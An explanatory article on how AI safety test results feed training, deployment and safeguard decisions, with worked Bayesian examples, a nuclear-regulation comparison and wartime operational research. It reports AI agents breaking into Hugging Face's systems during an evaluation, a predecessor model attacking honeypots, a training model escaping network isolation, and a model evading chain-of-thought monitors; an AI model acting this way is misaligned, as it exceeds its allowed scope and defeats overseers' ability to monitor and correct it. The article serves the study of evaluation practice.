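# How Quantitative Analysis Enters AI Safety Evaluation Decisions

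## Which decisions do AI safety evaluations feed?

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that build the most capable models run these tests during training and before release. The results inform decisions about whether to continue a training run, what protections the model needs and who may use it. The analysts who design, run and interpret the tests mostly don't make those decisions. Each decision has an owner, an executive or committee with the authority to make it and the duty to answer for it. Between the analysts' work and the owner's decision, there is a lot of scoring, discussion and summarising.

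In most evaluations, testers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* distinguishes tests of a system's capabilities, tests for bad behaviour and tests of a company's protections. OpenAI ran all three kinds on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

ExploitBench is a capability test that measures whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. For each of 41 flaws, the model gets the source code, the patch that fixed the flaw and a short description, and it earns credit for up to 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choosing. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document it published with the model to report its tests and safety judgements.

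OpenAI developed the behaviour test after an accident in July 2026, when its agents, working on a different hacking evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI put the hardest tasks from that evaluation in a simulated environment with "honeypots", bait targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, attacked the honeypots in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

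Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model could do, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and security. OpenAI tested refusals by sending Astra and Sol a set of hacking jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them and Sol refused 59%. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, not the separate classifiers OpenAI runs to detect abuse.

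A capability score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory troubleshooting and hard-to-find know-how, with 80% as the mark for concern. Astra got 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, so it could be above or below the 80% mark. For the most dangerous areas, OpenAI therefore tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, one that doesn't refuse.

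### Thresholds, frameworks and the documents around them

Developers can compare a test score with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. A developer sets its thresholds and links test results to decisions in a published policy called a safety framework. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies with a safety framework.

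OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment if a model reaches the High level. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, whatever its release plans. For hacking, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

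Besides system cards, developers write safety cases and risk reports, which argue from evidence to a conclusion about risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use; the practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), though the company says it is still working towards full safety cases. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for when these reports appear, what the company may redact and how outsiders review them.

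### The decisions, in order

The earliest decision is whether to continue a training run, and the evidence for it is rough. A benchmark may reveal little about a half-trained model, so developers watch indicators that take little compute, such as scores on automated tests or perplexity (how well the model predicts text), and investigate further when the numbers differ sharply from the pattern of earlier models. OpenAI also monitors what its models do during training, and after the Hugging Face break-in it extended this monitoring to every reinforcement learning run in which a model at Sol's level or above uses tools. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise they should pause the work.

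Stopping training is expensive. After the break-in, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" without naming a sum, and puts the computing used for monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. Then on September 20 a model in training got past its network isolation, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Stopping can also put a laboratory behind its rivals. OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories hold to comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026),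 a Greek report. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the delay was unconnected with any incident.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. This can be risky because employees can connect the model to the open internet, the company's code and its internal systems. The model's behaviour matters most at this stage, specifically whether it stays within its assigned scope and security limits. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that can block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before staff could use the model widely as a coding agent. The result has to arrive before that access opens. Delay slows research, since engineers go without the newest model and experiments wait. In mid-August, a significant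 number of OpenAI's workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure environments.

To choose safeguards, analysts first test whether the model crosses a threshold and, if it does, test whether the protections work. The Frontier Model Forum estimated that automated comparisons with older models take days, and that closer work on a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something unexpected turns up. Much of this testing happens near the end of development. Some developers avoid the wait by installing safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible result and continuing to test while they deploy to a limited group. This approach can inconvenience users. OpenAI warned Astra's customers that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

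By the time of release, the decision owner should have all of these results plus those of outside testers, who often come last and get little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed to five business days with Astra and got four, according to NPR. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, put the usual notice at 10 to 14 days. Findings that arrive this late are harder to act on because many other people have already prepared the launch, and delaying it raises the fear that a competitor will ship first.

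A company can also release a model to only some people, or restrict or withdraw it after release. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding and attacking software vulnerabilities, only to a few customers it had screened, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. After release, the evidence comes from monitoring, newly found jailbreaks and actual incidents, and waiting for more of it prolongs exposure to the risk instead of postponing it. Restrictions can also block legitimate work, and OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Being able to change a deployment quickly helps much more with harms that build up gradually than with a sudden, severe one.

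### Following one result: Astra's 100%

The ExploitBench score shows how a result moves from a test to a decision, and how much drops away en route.

The process starts with the analysts who run the test. Astra had five attempts at each flaw, and one full success earned the same credit as five. The 100% score therefore doesn't measure how reliably Astra succeeds. Because it is the maximum score, it also doesn't show how much more the model could do.

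Someone then has to read the transcripts, because nobody can tell from a score alone how the model earned it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the V8 flaw it was given, but recalled a different one from the past and got in through that. OpenAI concluded that contamination, meaning exposure to the test's material in training, might have inflated the score. Its analysts built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

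Security experts at OpenAI also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, supervising for safety but giving no hints. Astra broke the browser after 29 hours, but that build turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with Sol's 34, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These findings don't by themselves settle whether Astra met the Critical threshold, which refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's published successes in this exercise concern one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's result is some evidence against meeting it. OpenAI took the more cautious reading and judged Astra Critical.

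OpenAI acted before it reached a firm finding on September 1. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, from a few days of results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. The announcement contains no scores, so it is unclear how much ExploitBench contributed to that first conclusion.

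The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, advises on safeguards. It can recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. For Astra, an internal report on safeguards informed both the group and the leadership. At this stage, the capability results are summarized in one word, "Critical", and the debate is about whether the safeguards are sufficient. The leadership learns of a caveat about one benchmark or one browser build only if someone reports it to them.

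The public gets even less detail. OpenAI published the system card with the model on September 3, and describes its section on safeguards as a summary of the internal report, without the details that could help attackers. Its blog post two days earlier had described the browser attack but left out the weaker build. The conclusion still holds because the second attempt worked, but the post makes the attack look easier than it was. On September 9, OpenAI clarified how the honeypot test related to Astra's training and expanded its warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, so people who read the card on release day saw Astra's zero with a less complete warning.

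### Three uses of a result

OpenAI used test results to decide to pause work on Astra in August. Results are used this way when a different result would have led to a different action. Outsiders can check this most easily when the developer has a decision rule, agreed before the test, that states which action follows from which result.

Other results change how people understand a risk without settling an immediate decision. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI still released Astra, but concluded that it needs ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum likewise notes that simulated attacks often help improve threat models and calibrate simpler tests, apart from any verdict on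 a particular model.

A result can also justify a decision that someone has already made. A later Frontier Model Forum report on outside assessment lists the selective use of supportive data, while dismissing contradictory findings, as a common flaw in safety reasoning. Defending a decision with evidence isn't necessarily dishonest, since a company that releases a model owes the public an explanation, and a system card is partly that. But readers can't tell from a published score whether it drove the decision or was picked out afterwards. Writing down methods and scoring criteria before the test helps to distinguish the two, although evaluators often discover a new test's faults only while running it.

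### Close to the decision, or independent of it

Analysts can affect a choice only if they know it is coming and have results ready while it is still open. That favours people close to the decision owner, who hear about a training run early, can read the transcripts and know which caveats matter. OpenAI made a similar point when it opened its laboratories to four outside evaluators in November 2026. It said access to staff, code and unreleased models gives assessors "the evidence and context" they need, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SecureBio's four days illustrate the constraints that more distant evaluators can face.

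Analysts are freer to report unwelcome results when they are more distant from the developer. An employee works to the same launch date as the people whose model they are testing, and an outside group needs the developer's permission to test the next model. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them, even though it takes no other compensation from them. Most large developers keep their testers separate from the teams that build the models, and some also separate them from the people who make the final decision. This separation relieves some of the pressure on testers, but it also leaves them less involved in deciding what their results mean.

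## How does a test result become advice on a decision?

An analyst who knows that a model solved 12 of 50 hacking tasks still has to work out what the decision owner should do. The usual method comes from decision theory. The analyst names the quantity the decision depends on, estimates it and states the uncertainty, allows for ability the test may have missed, compares how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, and recommends an action. The arithmetic is easy, so most of the difficulty is in finding the numbers to use.

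### Naming the quantity

The score itself is rarely the quantity that matters. Someone deciding whether to let an AI agent loose on a company's systems wants to know how much damage to expect. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for evaluating AI systems, splits the expected loss from one kind of failure into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm

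For the agent, these are the chance that it leaves its assigned scope in a given session, the chance that monitoring doesn't stop it in time, and how severe the damage would be if it isn't stopped. Each factor needs its own evidence. Behaviour tests help estimate the first and safeguard tests the second, while the third usually needs someone who knows the systems at risk. All three depend on the agent's tools and permissions, so a score for the model without them covers only part of the problem.

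The formula leaves out harm that occurs without any malfunction, such as a model competently helping someone build a weapon. Srivastava treats misuse as a separate pathway and says nobody has yet tested whether the procedure improves decisions. For misuse, developers mostly ask the simpler question of how likely the model is to be over a capability threshold.

### What 50 failures in a row can show

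Suppose testers give a model 50 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. The observed success rate is 0%, but a model that succeeds occasionally could easily fail 50 times running. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 straight failures is (1 − p)^50. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

So the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The confidence level means a model with any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty.

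For larger numbers of runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, which doctors know as the rule of three. Doctors face the same problem when a surgeon has seen no complications in 50 operations, which doesn't show that the operation is free of them. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who in 1995 were already urging their colleagues to report an upper bound for complications that had not yet occurred.

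The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as testers add runs. They need 299 runs without a failure to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. For a model that handles millions of requests, even a 0.1% rate means thousands of failures.

The runs also have to be independent, and in AI testing they often aren't. If testers run ten scenarios five times each, and the model does the same thing every time within a scenario, they have only ten independent observations, and the bound is 26%. OpenAI's report that Astra attacked the honeypots in none of its tests is therefore more reassuring if the tests covered many distinct situations.

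The 5.8% figure is an upper bound on the success rate, not an estimate of it. If every success rate seemed equally likely before the test, the average estimate after 50 failures is 1 in 52, or 1.9%. A calculation of expected loss should use that average. Using 5.8% instead adds a margin of caution, which may be sensible, but the analyst should tell the decision owner about it.

So far, this section has covered failures that testers thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the combined probability of every kind of failure that hasn't yet appeared. The intuition is that if many kinds of failure have appeared exactly once, there are probably other kinds that testers haven't seen. The bound holds even if testers check it after every run and stop testing whenever they like, which helps evaluators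 who have a launch deadline. However, it assumes that the test cases resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

### Allowing for weak elicitation

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that capability tests give only a lower bound on risk, because testers can fail to elicit a model's full ability. If their prompts never elicit it, they learn little more from 3,000 failed runs than from 50.

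Weak elicitation lowers a test's sensitivity, which is the chance that the test flags a model that is over the threshold. Sensitivity is therefore the natural place to account for weak elicitation in the calculation. Specificity is the chance that the test clears a model that is under the threshold. Together, sensitivity and specificity determine how much a clean result should change anyone's opinion.

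*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the size of this effect. Its example uses a fixed set of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and assumes that an unsafe model would give a harmful answer to 0.1% of them and an acceptable model to 0.05%. A test with no harmful answers then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.77, so someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that it was unsafe should now think the chance is 16%. The same benchmark gives much stronger evidence when harmful answers are more common. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts with no harmful answers are enough to cut the odds by a factor of ten.

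Skilled attackers can learn much more from each attempt. In another of Kaur's examples, a testing campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark at the 0.1% harm rate would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match that. But a campaign that also breaks 90% of unsafe models is nearly useless if it breaks 85% of safe ones. These rates are illustrative. In practice, testers struggle to measure sensitivity for the worst dangers because they'd need models known to be over the threshold.

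### A worked example

In an invented case, a developer must decide whether to add expensive safeguards to a new model before release. Before testing, the analysts think there is a 20% chance that the model is over the threshold. The test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be over the threshold, and the test would flag 160 of them and miss 40. The other 800 would be under it, and the test would clear 720 and wrongly flag 80. Of the 760 negative results, 40 would come from models over the threshold, so a model that tests negative has a 5.3% chance of being over it.

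If a test result lowers the chance that a model is over the threshold from 20% to 5.3%, whether to release it without safeguards depends on the losses from the two possible errors. Suppose adding the safeguards loses 1 unit of value but fully prevents a loss of 30 units that would otherwise follow if the model is over the threshold. Adding them unnecessarily loses 1 unit, while leaving them out when the model is dangerous loses 30. The safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance of danger times 30 is more than 1, which means any chance above 1 in 30, or 3.3%. At 5.3%, they are still worth adding.

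The developer should add the safeguards whatever the test result, because the chance is above the 3.3% threshold either way: 5.3% after a negative result and 67% after a positive one. With no test, the chance is 20%, so the developer should add them then too. The test has no value for this decision because it can't change it.

If better elicitation raises the sensitivity to 95% and nothing else changes, the test misses only 10 of the 200 dangerous models. A model that tests negative then has a 10 in 730 chance, or 1.4%, of being dangerous. That is below the break-even point, so the developer can skip the safeguards when the result is negative.

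| | 80% sensitivity | 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold, flagged | 160 | 190 |
| Over the threshold, missed | 40 | 10 |
| Under the threshold, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Under the threshold, cleared | 720 | 720 |
| Chance of danger after a negative result | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Expected loss after a negative result, without safeguards | 1.58 | 0.41 |
| Best action after a negative result | Add safeguards | Skip safeguards |
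| Value of the test | 0 | 0.43 |

The last row compares the average cost with and without the test. Without it, the developer always adds safeguards, which cost 1 unit. With the better test, the developer adds them only in the 27% of cases where the result is positive. In the other 73%, it skips them and accepts a small risk, with an expected loss of 0.41 units. The average cost is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.41 = 0.57 units, so the test saves 0.43 units.

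### What a test is worth

Decision theorists call this saving the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. The idea is decades old, and *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces it back at least to the statistician David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments.

Optimal use of the result is a strong condition, so the calculation gives an upper limit on what a test could contribute. In practice, a good test has no value if the decision owner ignores the result or receives it after the launch.

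Analysts can also use this calculation for planning, because they can do it before running any tests. In the example, the result can change the decision only if the test's sensitivity is above about 88%. An analyst who has a test with 80% sensitivity and a spare month should spend that month on elicitation. Writing more questions of the same kind won't help unless they catch models that the existing ones miss. A perfect test would save 0.8 units, so no amount of testing is worth more than that for this decision. If waiting for the result would lose the developer more than the test would save, the developer should add the safeguards without waiting. Like the 80% test, a saturated test, on which every new model scores near the maximum, has little value because analysts know roughly what they'll conclude before they run it.

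A test that is worthless for one decision may be valuable for another. The developer in the example might also be deciding whether to publish the model's weights. The safeguards would no longer protect anyone once the weights were public, so the calculation would give a different result.

The assumption that the safeguards work perfectly is optimistic. If they prevent only half of the loss, they save 15 units and the break-even chance rises to 6.7%. The 80% test then does change the decision, because after a negative result the safeguards aren't worth using. Analysts can't tell how useful a capability test is without some idea of how well the safeguards work.

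### Recommending an action

Besides deciding whether to add safeguards, developers can usually choose how to release a model or whether to delay it. Bowen and colleagues base their advice on testing a model twice, once without its safeguards and once with them. If the model shows no dangerous ability without safeguards and refuses dangerous requests with them, the developer can probably release it in any form, even with open weights. If it shows no dangerous ability but doesn't reliably refuse dangerous requests, release may still be fine, but the developer should improve the refusals before the next, more capable model. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be safe behind a controlled interface, as long as the company keeps the weights secure. A dangerous model that doesn't refuse reliably shouldn't be released until its safeguards improve.

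Real results often fall between these cases. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a scheme for businesses adopting generative AI, uses two thresholds for each measure. One is the minimum for any use, and the other is the level at which use can expand without extra controls. The people responsible agree on both before they see any results. Analysts then compare the pessimistic end of the confidence interval with the thresholds. If that end falls between them, the advice is limited use with closer review and a date for reaching the higher level. If the interval spans both thresholds, the advice is to collect more data.

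"Collect more data" is valid advice, though it is often unpopular near a launch. It should come with an interim action, because the developer still has to decide what to do with the model while the data is collected.

### One trial, two readings

The most careful public study of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology shows how heavily advice can depend on how one statistical interval is read. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic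 sequence. They were given goals but no protocols, and chose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was far from statistically significant.

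A company could truthfully report this result, which rests on nine successes, as "no significant difference", and a critic could reply, just as truthfully, that the trial doesn't exclude a large effect, because the interval includes the possibility that AI more than doubles a novice's chances.

The researchers had expected far higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and chose a sample that would give them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. But the tasks proved much harder than they had thought. The researchers calculated that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have come out "not significant" even if AI had doubled them.

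In the terms of the worked example, that's a test with 36% sensitivity. Someone who put a 20% chance on AI doubling the odds and 80% on it having no effect should still put about 14% on doubling after a non-significant result. By a standard approximation, a similar trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Running a trial of that size for eight weeks would be very expensive.

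Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate for the core sequence was 1.3, although the AI group had done slightly worse in the raw results. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and grew its cells successfully about six days sooner. So a modest benefit seems more likely than none. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than an analysis planned in advance.

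What an analyst should tell a decision owner depends on how large an effect would change the decision. If the developer would add safeguards only for a fivefold increase, the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't need them, at least for novices like these. If a doubling would be enough, the trial is inconclusive, and the decision has to be based on the consequences of each possible error. In either case, "no significant difference" is poor advice because it omits the interval and the size of effect that would change the decision.

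The result also goes out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill at using them were both improving. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reported a reanalysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. These findings weaken the most reassuring explanation of the trial's result, that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill no chatbot can teach, and they make the 2025 result a poor guide to a release decision now.

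### How nuclear regulators use a calculated risk

Few institutions have as much practice at this as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. Since 1995 its policy has been to use calculated accident risks more in its decisions, but only to complement older engineering rules. The commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) explains how this works when an owner wants to change a plant's licence, for instance to test certain valves less often.

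The owner builds a model of how accidents could happen at the plant, with failure rates for the equipment and the operators, and calculates how much the change would raise the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core. If the increase is below one in a million per reactor per year, the Commission will consider the request without requiring the owner to calculate the plant's total risk. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, it will consider the request only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below one in 10,000. If the increase is above one in 100,000, it normally won't consider the request. The limits for a large early release of radioactivity are ten times stricter.

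The Commission says the decision is "not driven solely by the numerical results". To be approved, the change must also comply with existing regulations, preserve safety margins and keep several independent layers of protection, and the owner must monitor its effects afterwards. The Commission treats the layers as insurance against accidents that nobody thought to include in the model. It calls the numerical limits indicative, and reviews a request more intensively the closer the result is to one of them.

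The Commission separates uncertainty about the numbers in the model, about whether the model is right, and about what the model leaves out. For the first kind, it compares the average estimate with the limit, as in an expected-loss calculation. Averaging doesn't address the other two, so owners have to identify the reasonable alternative assumptions that would move the result towards unacceptable, and show that the conclusion still holds under them or explain why they don't apply. An owner who lacks confidence in the analysis can compensate by restricting the change.

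AI developers could copy most of this. They could compare an estimate with a limit, require independent layers of safeguards whatever the estimate is, and release a model to fewer people when the analysis is weak. But they lack nuclear engineers' long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and their agreed standard for building the models. Even with these, the Commission says that nobody can yet calculate how the quality of a plant's organisation affects its risk. The nuclear limits also come from public goals that the Commission adopted in 1986, under which a reactor may add only 0.1% to the other risks people face, whereas AI developers choose their own limits.

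### Are the numbers just guesses?

For catastrophic risks, nobody knows the inputs to this calculation. No one has a record of past AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate the 20% prior chance, and the loss of 30 units has no firmer basis. Kaur describes the base rates for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as contested and largely unmeasured. Srivastava refuses to put a price on non-monetary harms and add them to financial ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates expected harm from AI-enabled hacking and concludes that, as of June 2026, internal use was the only arrangement clearly within its acceptable range for the most advanced models. But it acknowledges that its inputs are scenario assumptions, and argues that the structure of the calculation matters more than the figures.

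A developer might prefer to skip the probabilities and set a threshold, releasing the model without the extra safeguards if it passes the test. Choosing a threshold still assumes something about the prior chance of danger and how bad each error is relative to the other, though it looks more objective and the developer perhaps doesn't notice the assumptions. With the 80% test from the worked example and a loss of 30, the rule makes sense only for someone who thinks the prior chance of danger is below about 13%. If the prior is 20%, it makes sense only if the loss is less than 19 times the cost of the safeguards. Kaur instead starts with the prior odds and the relative severity of the two errors, and derives the deployment threshold from them.

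I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, because writing the guesses down also shows which of them matter.

With a prior of 20%, the 95% test can change the decision if the loss is between about 1.4 and 73 times the cost of the safeguards. Two people who put the loss at 10 and 60 times that cost don't need to settle their disagreement, because they would agree on what to do after either result. Someone who puts it at 1,000 times will want the safeguards whatever the result, and no feasible improvement in the test will change that. Developers that install strong safeguards first and finish testing later are acting on much the same view.

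Thresholds still have an advantage that the reply omits. People who disagree about the prior and the loss can sometimes agree on a threshold, and outsiders can check whether a developer kept to it. Explicit probabilities are easier to manipulate. In the example, an analyst under pressure to approve the release could simply lower the prior from 20% to 13%, and nobody could prove the new figure wrong. The nuclear practice of showing which assumptions would reverse the conclusion is a partial defence, because a decision owner who sees that the advice changes at 13% knows to question the prior.

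## What did military analysts learn by working beside commanders?

Writing down the assumptions behind advice helps only if the decision owner reads them and is willing to act. Armies and navies have more experience with this problem than AI developers do. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States put civilian scientists in the headquarters of combat commanders. The scientists called their work operational research, the study of how best to use the forces and weapons already available.

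The Royal Air Force (RAF) started with radar researchers. In September 1939 a team of them led by Harold Larnder joined the headquarters of Fighter Command, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). The physicist Patrick Blackett formed a similar group for the anti-aircraft guns in September 1940. In March 1941 he moved to Coastal Command, which hunted German submarines (U-boats) from the air, and in January 1942 he took charge of operational research at the Admiralty, the headquarters of the Royal Navy. Bomber Command got its own section in September 1941, under the civil servant Basil Dickins.

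These sections worked inside the headquarters, alongside the staff officers. Larnder and Dickins were also scientific advisers to their commanders-in-chief. None of the scientists could give orders. An RAF memorandum of the time justified this division of labour on the grounds that military operations involve probability and error, which scientists are trained to handle, while the ablest officers are needed in command and have no time for detailed analysis.

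Commanders also needed someone with no stake in the results. Crews that dropped depth charges near a U-boat tended to claim a kill, and bomber crews often reported destroying targets that photographs showed they had missed by miles. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked in the Bomber Command section, describes these claims in *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006).

### How the American group joined the admiral's staff

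Captain Wilder Baker, who ran a small anti-submarine unit for the US Navy, met Blackett in Britain and in March 1942 asked for an American equivalent of Blackett's group. Baker's unit couldn't tell the commander in chief how many hours aircraft had flown on patrol or how many submarines they had sighted. The physicist Philip Morse started the American group that spring. In June it moved to Washington and joined the staff of Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US fleet. The navy had fiercely resisted giving civilians any authority, according to HistoryNet, and Morse recalled that the officers never seemed to know "whether to ask us or order us to do things".

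In July 1943 King made the group part of Tenth Fleet, his new headquarters for the anti-submarine war. He commanded the fleet in name but left the daily work to others, according to the U-boat Archive.

The analysts had wide access to operational records and to the operations themselves. The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945) describes punched-card files of sightings, attacks and sinkings, which staff updated daily. Members posted to regional headquarters in New York and Miami worked closely with the operations officers, read the detailed records and helped plan operations. Others flew on missions or went on a submarine patrol. Field work took more than a third of the group's effort.

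In return, the Navy controlled who saw the findings. Tenth Fleet had to clear them, partly for secrecy and partly to stop unchecked results from spreading. From October 1944 the group could begin a study without being asked, but an officer on King's staff set its priorities and decided who received its reports. Most of its output was written advice to particular officers, who were free to ignore it.

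The report is the group's own account of its success, so it deserves some caution. King's behaviour is better evidence of the group's value. In August 1945, with the war won, he asked the Secretary of the Navy to keep the group going at about a quarter of its size. The group had about 70 scientists at the time and cost $800,000 a year.

An early British success shows why analysts needed access to the details of operations. Aircraft were dropping depth charges set to explode at 100 feet or deeper. This setting came from a reasonable estimate of the average U-boat's depth, given that it had about 50 seconds to dive before the aircraft arrived. E. J. Williams, a physicist working with Blackett, realised that a U-boat with that much warning would also have moved sideways, so the aircrew wouldn't know where to aim. They could aim accurately only at U-boats that had dived late and were still near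 the surface, and a charge with a lethal radius of 20 feet couldn't harm those if it exploded at 100 feet. The analysts recommended a setting of about 25 feet, and the proportion of successful attacks rose sharply.

### Blackett's convoy study

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by warships. Royal Navy doctrine was against very large convoys. Blackett came to the question of convoy size while studying how well escorts protected the ships. According to McCue's *Blackett's War*, a review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name, he found that the number of ships lost per convoy barely depended on how many ships were in it. In Blackett's later account, convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5% of their ships, while convoys averaging 54 had lost 1.1%.

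American analysts found much the same pattern in 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* gives their figures. The loss rates in the last column below are estimates based on about 20, 40 and 60 ships per convoy, the middle of each size range.

| Merchant ships | Average escorts | Days with a sinking, per convoy | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate loss rate |
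|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

If U-boats sink k ships from a convoy of n, the loss rate is k/n. If the convoy doubles to 2n ships and k stays the same, the rate halves to k/(2n). The same ships also cross in half as many convoys, so the U-boats get half as many chances to attack.

To rely on this, the Navy needed a reason to think k would stay the same. A U-boat has to find the convoy, get past the escorts and hit a ship, and a larger convoy could make any of these easier.

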